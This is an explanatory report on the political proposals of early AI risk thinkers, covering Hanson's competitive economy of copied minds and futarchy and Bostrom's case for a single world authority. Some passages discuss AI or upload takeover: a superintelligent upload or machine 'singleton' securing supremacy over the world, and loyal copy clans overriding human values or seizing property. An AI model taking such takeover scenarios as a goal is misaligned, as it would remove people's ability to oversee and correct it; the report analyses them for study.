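# What early AI risk thinkers wanted done: proposals from world government to free markets

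## Who the early AI risk thinkers were and why their politics are disputed

The early AI risk thinkers were a small group of writers who argued, from the late 1980s onwards, that machines more capable than people might end human history or change it past recognition. They included an engineer, an economist, a sociologist, several philosophers and a self-taught AI theorist. They met on mailing lists and at conferences, founded institutes and sat on one another's boards. Because such machines could kill everyone or give a few people enormous power, they also wrote about the politics of who should control them. Their answers ranged from a competitive economy of copied minds to a single authority over the whole world.

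Most early AI risk thinkers came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The dispute about their politics stems from this background, because the best-known transhumanist group of the 1990s, the Extropians, was strongly libertarian. Some later writers have also described the study of AI risk that grew up around it as libertarian.

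### The organisations and the people in them

The oldest of the organisations is the Foresight Institute. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, or building things by placing individual molecules. In the same year, he and his then wife Christine Peterson founded Foresight to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use (Bostrom 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). AI was a side interest at first, but by 2001 Foresight's gatherings included a session on the Singularity, the expected moment when self-improving AI rapidly transforms the world.

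The Extropians began with the magazine *Extropy*, whose title is a metaphorical opposite of "entropy". Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The group's mailing list mattered more than the magazine or the institute. Nick Bostrom names the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among its more thoughtful regulars, and More, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, counts Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the participants. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Drexler, Julian Assange and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The members were varied enough that a subscription is weak evidence of anyone's politics.

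The written record of the list is also incomplete. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reacted with horror when another member told him that the list was older than he had thought and had once admitted only paying members, and that nobody had archived its early days. Claims about what the first Extropians believed therefore rely on the magazine and on people's memories.

Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 with the British utilitarian David Pearce. By Bostrom's account, they wanted it to be open to transhumanists across the political spectrum and more respectable than the earlier movement, which critics had found cultish. The WTA stayed a loose network until James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, became its secretary and gave it a constitution and local groups. It later changed its name to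 Humanity+.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute is now known for warning about AI, but its founders meant to build it. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In an announcement reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky describes the long-term purpose as designing and teaching the "seed AI" that would grow into the first AI beyond human level.

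In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that describes its outlook as "technoprogressive". It hopes technology will bring freedom and flourishing within democratic societies, and it wants public policy to make that technology safe and fairly shared. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The first grant covered three years, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), but the institute lasted nineteen, closing on 16 April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces the closure to a long quarrel with the university's philosophy faculty.

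| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Others from the circle who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Drexler, Peterson | Yudkowsky |
| Extropy Institute (magazine from 1988) | 1992 | More, Morrow | Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Drexler (on the mailing list) |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Bostrom, Pearce | Hughes, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Goertzel |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Yudkowsky, B. Atkins, S. Atkins | Goertzel |
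| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | 2004 | Bostrom, Hughes | Goertzel |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Bostrom | Sandberg, Hanson, Drexler |

Many of these thinkers also worked in the same organizations. In *WTA Officers and Membership*, Hughes (2002) announced a WTA board with Bostrom as chair, himself as secretary, and Pearce, Sandberg and Yudkowsky as members. When Bostrom and Hughes left the board in January 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel became chair, and IEET (2010) called all three men "IEETers". Goertzel had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research. At Oxford, Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires, Hanson became a research associate and Drexler later joined the senior staff. In 2006, FHI started the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which later became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, grew out of it. Yudkowsky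 also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk.

All this shows that these people knew each other's arguments well, but it shows much less about whether they agreed. Hughes said he posted the board's names because some readers kept confusing his views with those of the association.

The period covered here runs from 1986, when Drexler published his book and Foresight was founded, to 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book grew out of a chapter on AI in a study of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. After 2014, people outside a small circle took up the subject. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, Ough writes, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

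This report also includes a later text, Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which discusses preventive policing, meaning the capacity to stop individuals and small groups before they commit a catastrophic act. Bostrom is as central to the circle as anyone, and leaving out what he wrote about surveillance would distort the picture of his politics. But a paper from 2019 cannot show what anyone on a mailing list thought in 1998, which will matter when the report draws conclusions about the early field from these proposals.

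### Superintelligence and uploads

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all fields. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 for a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The better machines could repeat the step, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Transhumanists never agreed about this. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some thought it more likely that AI would never bring any very sudden change.

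Much of the political disagreement depends on that point. If one project starts the explosion and gets far ahead of the others, no rival can check it, and the goals of the machine or its builders may determine everyone's future. If many projects advance at roughly the same pace, competition, law and diplomacy can still influence the outcome.

An upload is a working computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, a machine would scan the brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares this with "porting" software to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works, and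 engineers might likewise upload a mind while knowing little about the brain beyond its smallest parts. Hanson's later writing calls an upload an emulation, or "em". FHI held a workshop on the idea in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap in 2008.

People dispute whether an upload would feel anything. Hanson avoids the question by pointing out that an upload would behave exactly as if it felt, so many people would believe it did. The economic consequences depend only on its behaviour. An upload can run faster than a biological brain, and its owner can copy it. A copy starts with all the skills of the original and needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware. No existing state has faced the political questions of who would pay for the copies, who would own them and who might forbid them.

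The two technologies also raise different fears. An upload starts with a human's memories and motives, and the worry is what happens when uploads multiply and compete. The worry about a superintelligence designed from scratch is that it might have any goals.

### The libertarian reading

On the libertarian reading, early AI risk thinkers shared a belief in free markets and a distrust of the state, and these politics shaped what they worried about. This reading has a basis in Extropian circles. Bostrom writes that extropianism at first had "a clear libertarian flavor", and that Max More later moved away from it, replacing the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society". In *Call To Libertarians*, an early subscriber recalls that libertarians recruited many of the list's first members.

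A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, calls the Extropians "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" and names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler as prominent members. The post offers no evidence about the individual politics of these four, though a reader will naturally conclude that they were all libertarians.

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp, gives a more careful history. Gleiberman (2023) writes in *Effective Altruism* that the Extropians of the 1980s and 1990s were "decidedly libertarian" and often openly hostile to government. She says Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce and others saw this as a liability by the late 1990s, and created the WTA, the IEET and FHI to distance transhumanism from Extropian politics. She thinks the change was largely in presentation. The mission was now justified by safety and the good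 of humanity, but the core agenda of superintelligent AI, space colonisation and human enhancement stayed the same. Bostrom's own account of the WTA's founding supports her claim that it was meant to create distance. The case is weaker for FHI, because Sandberg's explanation of how the institute began covers Martin's money and the big questions that academic funders avoid, but not any wish to escape the Extropians.

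Even if Gleiberman's history is entirely correct, it does not establish the libertarian reading, because wanting a technology does not commit someone to a particular view of the state. Two people can both want superintelligence and disagree completely about whether a company, a parliament or a world authority should build it.

The range of proposals helps test whether a common distrust of government shaped this circle. If it did, its members' proposals should lean towards markets, private arrangements and weak states. Calls for a world-level authority or strong international institutions, from people on the same boards and mailing lists, would be strong evidence against shared politics. They would be weaker evidence against a shared view of the risks, because people who disagree about remedies may still have identified the same dangers and missed the same ones.

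### Three questions for every proposal

The same three questions apply to each proposal: who makes the final decisions, what they may enforce by coercion, and whether the author is forecasting, analysing or recommending.

The main divide over who decides is between a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest, and what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. How much coercion people live under is a separate question. A supreme authority might enforce one rule, such as a ban on murder, and leave people free in everything else, while a world of two hundred sovereign states might contain many that watch their citizens all day. So we can't infer how much coercion a writer favors from whether they want one supreme power or several.

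The last question takes more care, since a single page often mixes all three kinds of statement. Hanson, for example, opens his essay by asking what would happen if people learned to make uploads before they learned to make human-level AI. He reasons that uploads would then reproduce quickly and wages would fall, though total wealth should rise. This is conditional analysis, and it could be sound even if uploads never arrive. A little later he calls the scenario "rather likely", which is a forecast that events can prove wrong. He also holds that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, than to try to delay or segregate them. Only that last statement is a prescription, a claim about what should be done. Someone might agree that wages would fall but conclude that governments should delay uploads for as long as they can. A reader who confuses the three kinds of statement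 may think Hanson wants low wages.

Writers can cause confusion too. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has criticised "speculative ethics", in which an author begins with an "if", a remote possibility, and slides to a "then", an urgent demand on policymakers, as though the possibility had become a fact. Gleiberman makes this charge against Bostrom, citing a 2003 passage in which, she says, he argues that we should plan as if superintelligent AI will arrive within fifty years. In the sentences she quotes, Bostrom makes the milder claim that nobody has good grounds for dismissing the possibility and that it "merits serious attention". He is recommending that people think about the possibility, which doesn't commit him to any particular law, treaty or form of government.

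## Robin Hanson's competitive economy of copied minds

In his closing remarks for *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with James Hughes, Hanson recalls writing "If Uploads Come First" over the Christmas break of 1993. He was halfway through his first year as a graduate student in economics, after nine years in AI research. He thought people who speculated about future technology knew plenty of physics and biology but little social science, so he applied some simple economics to the scenario he considered most important. *Extropy* published the essay in 1994.

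Of the early texts, Hanson's comes closest to what the libertarian reading would predict. It describes an economy with no supreme authority, a great deal of competition and little regulation. But people disagree about how much of the text is a proposal.

### How copying pushes wages down

The argument assumes that engineers will be able to build computers as powerful as a brain long before anyone knows how to program human-level intelligence into them. Human labour would then stay valuable, most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work, and anyone who could cheaply supply more human workers, in the form of uploads, could make a lot of money.

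Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse, her job and her paintings, and the copy would start with only her skills. She might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. The copy can even start in debt, because a lender can buy its new brain and body and take repayment out of its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that minimum plus the repayments, another copy can cover its own costs.

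Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it is close to the lowest that any upload willing to copy itself will accept. Even if most uploads find the idea repellent and refuse, a few willing ones are enough to push wages down, provided there are too many of them to collude. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one woman now make up a large share of the profession. The same happens in other trades, because lenders will also pay to train copies for a new job if its wage covers the cost of training.

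Hanson expects several obstacles to slow the fall in wages but not prevent it. Early uploads would have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by watching colleagues, which takes time, and a large family of copies may lack the variety of thought that creative work needs.

Wages could stop falling at one of two floors. The lower is subsistence, the least an upload can live on. The higher depends on values, because wages stop falling when no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going rate. If people's values stayed as they are now, wages would stop at the higher floor, since few people who would make productive uploads want to work for bare survival. But Hanson thinks values would change quickly.

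### Selection for people who accept hard lives

The industrial economy is only about a dozen generations old, so evolution has had little time to act on human values since it began. Economic growth may also soon outpace the rate at which people can have babies. With uploads, however, a copy starts with exactly the values of its original, and a new generation takes only as long as a factory needs to build the hardware. The uploads who will accept the least pay therefore make the most copies, and most of the population soon descends from a few people who, in Hanson's words, "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

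Over many generations, selection favours lineages that spend only on what earns the best long-term return, whether that is copies, training or rest. It doesn't favour poverty for its own sake. An upload who made copies just because she liked having them around would become numerous for a while and then lose out to thriftier rivals.

Attitudes to death would shift too. A new copy might have a small chance of making a fortune and a large chance of running out of money and losing its brain and body. Many people today would refuse that gamble. Others might think such a death no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what happened after the copying. Hanson expects people with this second attitude to take over the population. He also expects almost no children, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child. He later applied similar reasoning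 to colonists spreading through space in "Burning the Cosmic Commons".

The selection argument is fairly strong if people differ, copies inherit those differences, and some people copy themselves more than others. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody stops them. Hanson knows this, and writes that the main limits on copying would be economic and political.

### Who gains and who loses

Wages fall, but Hanson argues that total wealth rises, because cheap labour makes land, factories and companies more productive and because investors collect interest on the loans that pay for copies. How an ordinary human fares then depends mainly on what they own.

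The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Wealth here means a person's capital plus the present value of their future wages. In the example, wages fall by 90% while capital triples in value.

| Illustration | Future wages | Capital | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with savings, before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Worker with savings, after | 6 | 120 | 126 |
| Worker without savings, before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
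| Worker without savings, after | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With these numbers, anyone who holds less than about 31% of their wealth as capital ends up poorer. The saver's gain of 26 is also far too small to cover the other worker's loss of 90. Any compensation would have to come from people who own much more, or from the uploads, whose earning power is part of the total that Hanson expects to grow. He claims that the transition makes it "possible to make almost everyone better off". Whether that happens depends on who owns what when the transition begins, and on what governments do afterwards.

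### What Hanson recommends

Hanson's plainest advice is that governments should not ban or delay uploading. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he writes, some country would develop it anyway. Delay could also make things worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then be cheaper to copy and could run faster from the start. They would gain a lead in experience that latecomers could never make up, and the change would come more suddenly, with a greater risk of war and unrest. Hanson even asks researchers to consider speeding up the technology.

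Hanson also wants uploads to live under the same institutions as humans, working alongside them and trading and lending through the same markets, because he thinks this would help keep the peace. He argues that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill the tall, but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warns against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

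Hanson advises individuals to diversify into assets such as shares and land so that they don't depend on wages alone. He also wants new financial institutions that would let people exchange a fraction of their future wages for a share in a mutual fund. He advises those who can't diversify to save more. This advice is sensible for people with money to spare, but it isn't much use to those living from one pay packet to the next.

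Hanson expects many people to ignore the advice and then turn to politicians for help. If voters force politicians to act, he says, the politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. He supports this state redistribution grudgingly, as something better than a ban, and notes in a footnote that, counted per copy, it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Elsewhere in the essay he warns that "especially heavy" taxes on uploads could provoke a revolt. The proposal and the warning are compatible only if there are so many uploads that a light tax on each raises a large sum, which is roughly what he predicts.

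### What *The Age of Em* adds

Hanson returned to the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016). The premise is the same, but he describes the world of the uploads, or ems, in more detail, including its cooling pipes and swear words. He also states his confidence more exactly than he did in 1994. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% regardless.

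The book puts nearly all ems at or near subsistence wages, whereas the essay had said that uploads would probably not become as poor as possible. Much of the new material concerns how employers would use copying. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose work doesn't carry over from one day to the next. The hospital saves her after one good night's sleep, runs a copy until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the saved version, so she never needs to sleep again. Ems could also retire by slowing down. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, and $10 in savings at 1% interest pays for it indefinitely. But the retired em gets only about a week of experience every twenty years, while everyone else moves very fast.

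Copies of the same person would form clans, which Hanson suggests as natural units for finance, legal liability and political representation. Because skilled labour would be so plentiful, he expects the world economy to double every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. The age might last only a year or two for humans, who would be wealthy retirees, but ems would experience millennia in that time.

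The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, reviewed the book for Econlib (2016) and found its reasoning not very rigorous. In a later Econlib post, the two debated monthly doubling, which Caplan thinks is absurd. He puts the odds at one in a million even if ems arrive, because faster growth runs into more and more bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, which both sped up growth enormously. Those jumps show that growth rates can change a great deal, but they are only two cases, and neither came close to monthly doubling. The claim that owners of capital would gain doesn't depend on growth that fast, since capital only has to triple in the illustration above.

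Caplan's point about the retirees is more damaging. If each generation of ems has just a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one of them does so in that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson answers that he only called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", based on humans and ems sharing the same laws and financial system, and that he can say little about what comes after the first year or two. Caplan's calculation assumes that the danger stays the same in every generation, and a society that had respected property for a thousand years might well go on doing so. But nearly all the wealth of the saver in the illustration is capital, and she would be left with 6 if ems took it.

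The two also disagree about slavery. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't use pain and the threat of death to make ems work, as Stalin did with his nuclear scientists. Hanson says he never ruled out slavery but doubts it would be common, because threats mostly improve routine physical work and ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan replies that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. An owner who runs many copies of the same person would also know exactly how much each could produce, and so how hard to push them. Hanson had himself warned in 1994 that pirates might steal one copy of an upload and torture millions more copies into working as slaves.

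### Forecast or advocacy?

Caplan also accuses Hanson of repeatedly switching between describing the age of em and promoting it. He calls this a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold one when the critics have left. His example is a passage in which Hanson tells readers who find subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived on them. When Caplan objected that no parent would find this comforting, Hanson answered, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". Caplan complains that a few days later Hanson goes back to promoting it.

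Alexander makes a similar point in a friendlier way, and calls the book partly a manifesto. Hanson often assumes that a more competitive future will adopt the best institutions, and then predicts that ems will use prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades.

Hanson had already faced the question in his debate with Hughes. He called the 1994 essay "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis", meaning that it mainly analyzed rather than prescribed. He explained that economists usually start with a model that has little regulation, because it is the simplest, and then add policies to see what changes. Starting there doesn't mean recommending no regulation. He had thought a bit about rules for uploads, found the subject messy, and chose to say nothing about it. He also denied being a libertarian economist.

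This is a fair description of most of the essay. The lawyer example is conditional analysis, which would be just as useful to someone who wanted to prevent the outcome. But a baseline can still bias the discussion. Hanson works out the unregulated world in detail and gives the alternatives only a few paragraphs, so readers get a vivid picture of only one future.

In the debate, Hanson did work through one alternative, a minimum wage for uploads. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload, the law sets the wage at $100, and a businessman needs 10,000 workers. Following the law costs him $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself costs $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies won't report him. To enforce the law, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently. No country could be allowed to offer a haven, so Hanson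 and Hughes agreed that the policy would need global governance. If they are right, there are few options between very low wages and a powerful global regulator.

Hanson also has a moral reason to view this future favorably. He told Hughes that bringing creatures into existence is good if their lives are worth living. A policy that raised upload wages by preventing most uploads from existing would therefore have a serious moral drawback, though he added that this needn't settle the matter. Hughes connected this to the repugnant conclusion, the view that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. So Caplan is right that Hanson likes the em world more than a neutral forecaster would. But the forecast doesn't depend on that moral view, and a reader can reject the view and still worry that the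 forecast is correct.

### Would an elite rule the uploads?

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes described Hanson's future as a mass of uploads working for subsistence under "a very few of the most successful", and called it a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied in 2006, on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list, that he had written nothing about an elite ruling over anyone. He had discussed, with disapproval, inequality between humans who had insured themselves against the change and those who hadn't. He said his scenario was compatible with either high or low concentration of capital. The division that mattered most to him was between humans and uploads, and to the extent that he took sides, he sided with the uploads, who were poorer.

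The essay mostly supports him. Hughes could have cited Hanson's remark that strong hierarchies might develop and that some uploads might be "gods" compared with others, but Hanson is discussing differences in speed and bodies there, not government. Hanson also suggests that billions of copies of a few dozen people could fill almost every job, but these copies would be workers, not rulers. Hughes's better point is that Hanson doesn't say what would stop great wealth from turning into political power.

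Hanson asked Hughes whom he would tax and whom he would pay. A clan with a million members may be very rich as a whole while each member is very poor. A human may have far more money than an upload and still be closer to starvation, because a human body costs much more to keep alive. Hughes said that taking from the rich and giving to the poor would be enough, but he later admitted that how to count a clan was "a really serious problem for the future".

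### Clans of loyal copies

In Hanson's economy, copies of the same person can compete with one another. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that evolution would instead favour copies that work for their group and even sacrifice themselves for it. He had compared such groups to social insects in an Oxford seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

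The argument starts from premises that Hanson shares. In *Superorganism*, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala trace most of the advantages of groups of copies to the ease of multiplying whichever minds prove most useful. A copy that will accept deletion for the good of its group needs less pay and less supervision than one that won't. Hanson had already predicted that uploads would come to care little about losing a copy, and it is a fairly short step from not minding one's own deletion to accepting it for the clan. A group whose members never betray one another could act together in ways that no army or company can today. Shulman concluded that such groups might override human values, though they might also help solve problems that need worldwide coordination. A group that outgrew all its rivals could end the competition that produced it.

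Hanson responded to Shulman's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He treated the paper as an extra argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He had disputed that belief at length in the debate that he and Yudkowsky (2013) later published as a book.

Hanson's other writing suggests why loyalty might not be enough for one clan to take over the whole economy. Organisations today lose efficiency as they grow, and betrayal is only one of the causes. A clan of a million devoted copies still has to learn what is happening and decide how to respond, and its members may all make the same mistakes because copy families lack variety, as Hanson remarked in 1994. These problems are less reassuring about a clan that only wanted to seize a government.

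### Futarchy and the competent world government

Hanson has also designed a form of government, futarchy, that might remove some of these limits on size. Voters choose the goals, and betting markets choose the policies. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) argues that democracies are bad at gathering and using information, while speculative markets seem to do it well. *Futarchy*, a short manifesto by Hanson, blames much of the gap between rich and poor countries on bad policies, which many poor democracies also adopt.

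Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and check it after the fact. Suppose someone proposes a new tariff. Traders buy and sell claims that pay more the higher the welfare measure turns out to be. In one market the trades stand only if the tariff passes, and in the other only if it fails. If claims trade at 52 in the market for passing it and 50 in the market for rejecting it, traders expect the tariff to help, and it becomes law. Traders can profit from useful knowledge but lose money if they bet on their prejudices.

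The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 2007 that values and beliefs don't separate easily. A more technical objection is that market prices may reflect correlation rather than cause. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this problem through a decade of earlier writing. If a government adopts emergency measures only when it has secret news of a crisis, claims in the market for adopting them will be cheap even if the measures would help, because adoption means that a crisis is coming. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says he has discussed this since 1999. His remedies are to let insiders trade, to announce the timing of a decision just before making it, and to use prices that depend on randomly made decisions, which reveal no secret news. These would help, but a legislature might object to deciding some laws at random.

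Futarchy was mostly a theory for a long time. In the abstract for *Public epistemics and futarchy*, a 2024 talk at the cryptocurrency conference Devcon, Hanson reported that substantial trials had begun within the previous year, especially in the governance of crypto projects.

In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson predicts that if futarchy succeeded, better decisions would let organisations grow larger, and that governments might take on more of social life. There might even be a world government. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he says that, like most of his colleagues, he tends to think there is too much government today, but that he is not "an axiomatic libertarian". His objection is that existing governments are not very competent and that the problems needing them are less severe than people think. He admits that if futarchy made government much more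 competent, there would be a lot more of it.

Hanson is less calm in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias that appears to date from about 2025. He had long feared that a world government might decay or forbid the colonisation of space, but he had not thought the danger close, because existing forms of government seemed too clumsy to run a whole world for long. Futarchy, the form of government he invented, might manage it, and the outcome would then depend on the goal people gave it. A world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping its residents happy could be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as its culture drifted towards extinction.

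A reader on Overcoming Bias asked why this worried Hanson when he was so relaxed about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. The reply, apparently from Hanson, was that many dangers come with any kind of descendant and few are specific to AI.

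## Bostrom's case for a single world-level authority

Hanson worries that a competent world government might last too long. Nick Bostrom started from much the same picture of competing uploads but came to fear a world with no supreme authority, in which competition slowly removes everything that makes life worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that if competition would lead to this outcome, only a single world authority could prevent it. Hanson and others commented on a draft he circulated in May 2001, so the argument is good evidence of what a leading member of the circle thought in its early years.

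### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives its top decision-making agency the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations falls well short of this, since it can't tax anyone or overrule its strongest members.

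A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify as a single world-level authority. So would a friendly superintelligent machine, if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans, or a "transcending upload", a copied human mind that had become superintelligent and taken over the world.

Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A universal moral code could also be a singleton if it were detailed enough to make the whole world act towards common goals. Such a code might spread to everyone if it told its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed it and could catch cheats, everyone else would benefit from joining too.

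The concept is therefore much broader than world government. A government of the whole Earth might not even qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could contain many different groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed, much like the guardian in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario.

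According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. His four examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution in a direction nobody wants. The inequality he has in mind would follow if one state or small group used a large technological lead to take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winners might then form a singleton themselves, but Bostrom thinks one created beforehand could have divided the gains more fairly.

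Such a broad concept is useful for comparing very different futures, but it weakens one part of the argument. If anything that reliably solves global coordination problems counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can solve them is nearly true by definition and gives little support to any particular form of government.

### How competition could remove what people value

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that the long record of evolutionary progress gives us good grounds to expect more. One problem is that only survivors can look at the record. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining planets would still look back on unbroken success. Bostrom grants that complexity and intelligence may keep rising, but he spends most of the paper asking whether the things we value have to rise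 with them.

Bostrom begins by describing how unusual the present is. Few people donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, as someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would, because human desires evolved before such banks existed. Children also take a decade and a half to mature. Both facts slow population growth, which has let the economy grow faster than the population and raised average incomes far above subsistence.

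Uploading would remove both limits on population growth, as in Hanson's upload economy. Bostrom thinks a population of freely copying uploads might double in days, and that any state promising each of them a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't solve this, because even if people expanded in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, and exponential population growth eventually overtakes any polynomial.

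Bostrom then describes two ways competition under these conditions could go wrong. In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language. An upload who buys arithmetic from a more efficient specialist firm does better than one who works it out himself. Uploads then outsource their speech, and later their decisions. The result could be a rich society full of intricate structures, none of them conscious, with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

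The weak point in the argument is the assumption that minds work better when split into separate modules. Bostrom concedes that the modules may need to fit one another so closely that human-sized minds remain the most efficient arrangement. He claims only that nobody has good reason to be confident of this.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious, but love, jokes, music and sport no longer help anyone to multiply, so people who do without them come to make up the population. They spend their lives on repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This seems the more plausible of the two scenarios, because it relies only on the kind of selection that Hanson described in 1994 and not on any theory of how consciousness arises.

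Art and humour might survive among future minds if those minds still need to impress one another. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and people may likewise make art and tell jokes partly to show off their abilities. Bostrom is sceptical, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Minds might also prove their qualities far more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them directly than by writing poems. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. Some displays aren't worth saving anyway, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. These replies only make the survival of art uncertain, but that is enough to support Bostrom's argument against complacency.

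### Why some people holding back is not enough

Bostrom calls those who stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake "eudaemonic" agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. They might seem able to carry on while others toil.

For example, suppose that one group reinvests everything and grows by 10% each period. Another group of equal size spends a little on music and friendship, so it grows by 9%.

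| Periods elapsed | Size of the drudges relative to the dancers | Dancers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 250 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 500 | 96 | 1% |

The ratio after 500 periods is (1.10/1.09)⁵⁰⁰, or about 96. Nobody has attacked the dancers, and they are more numerous than ever. They have been outcompeted only in the sense that their share of the whole is shrinking. Bostrom distinguishes this from the ordinary evolutionary sense, which ends in extinction, but he regards both as disasters. The drudges take up space, sunlight and matter that the dancers could have put to better use, and he doubts that the dancers could protect their property from such powerful neighbours forever.

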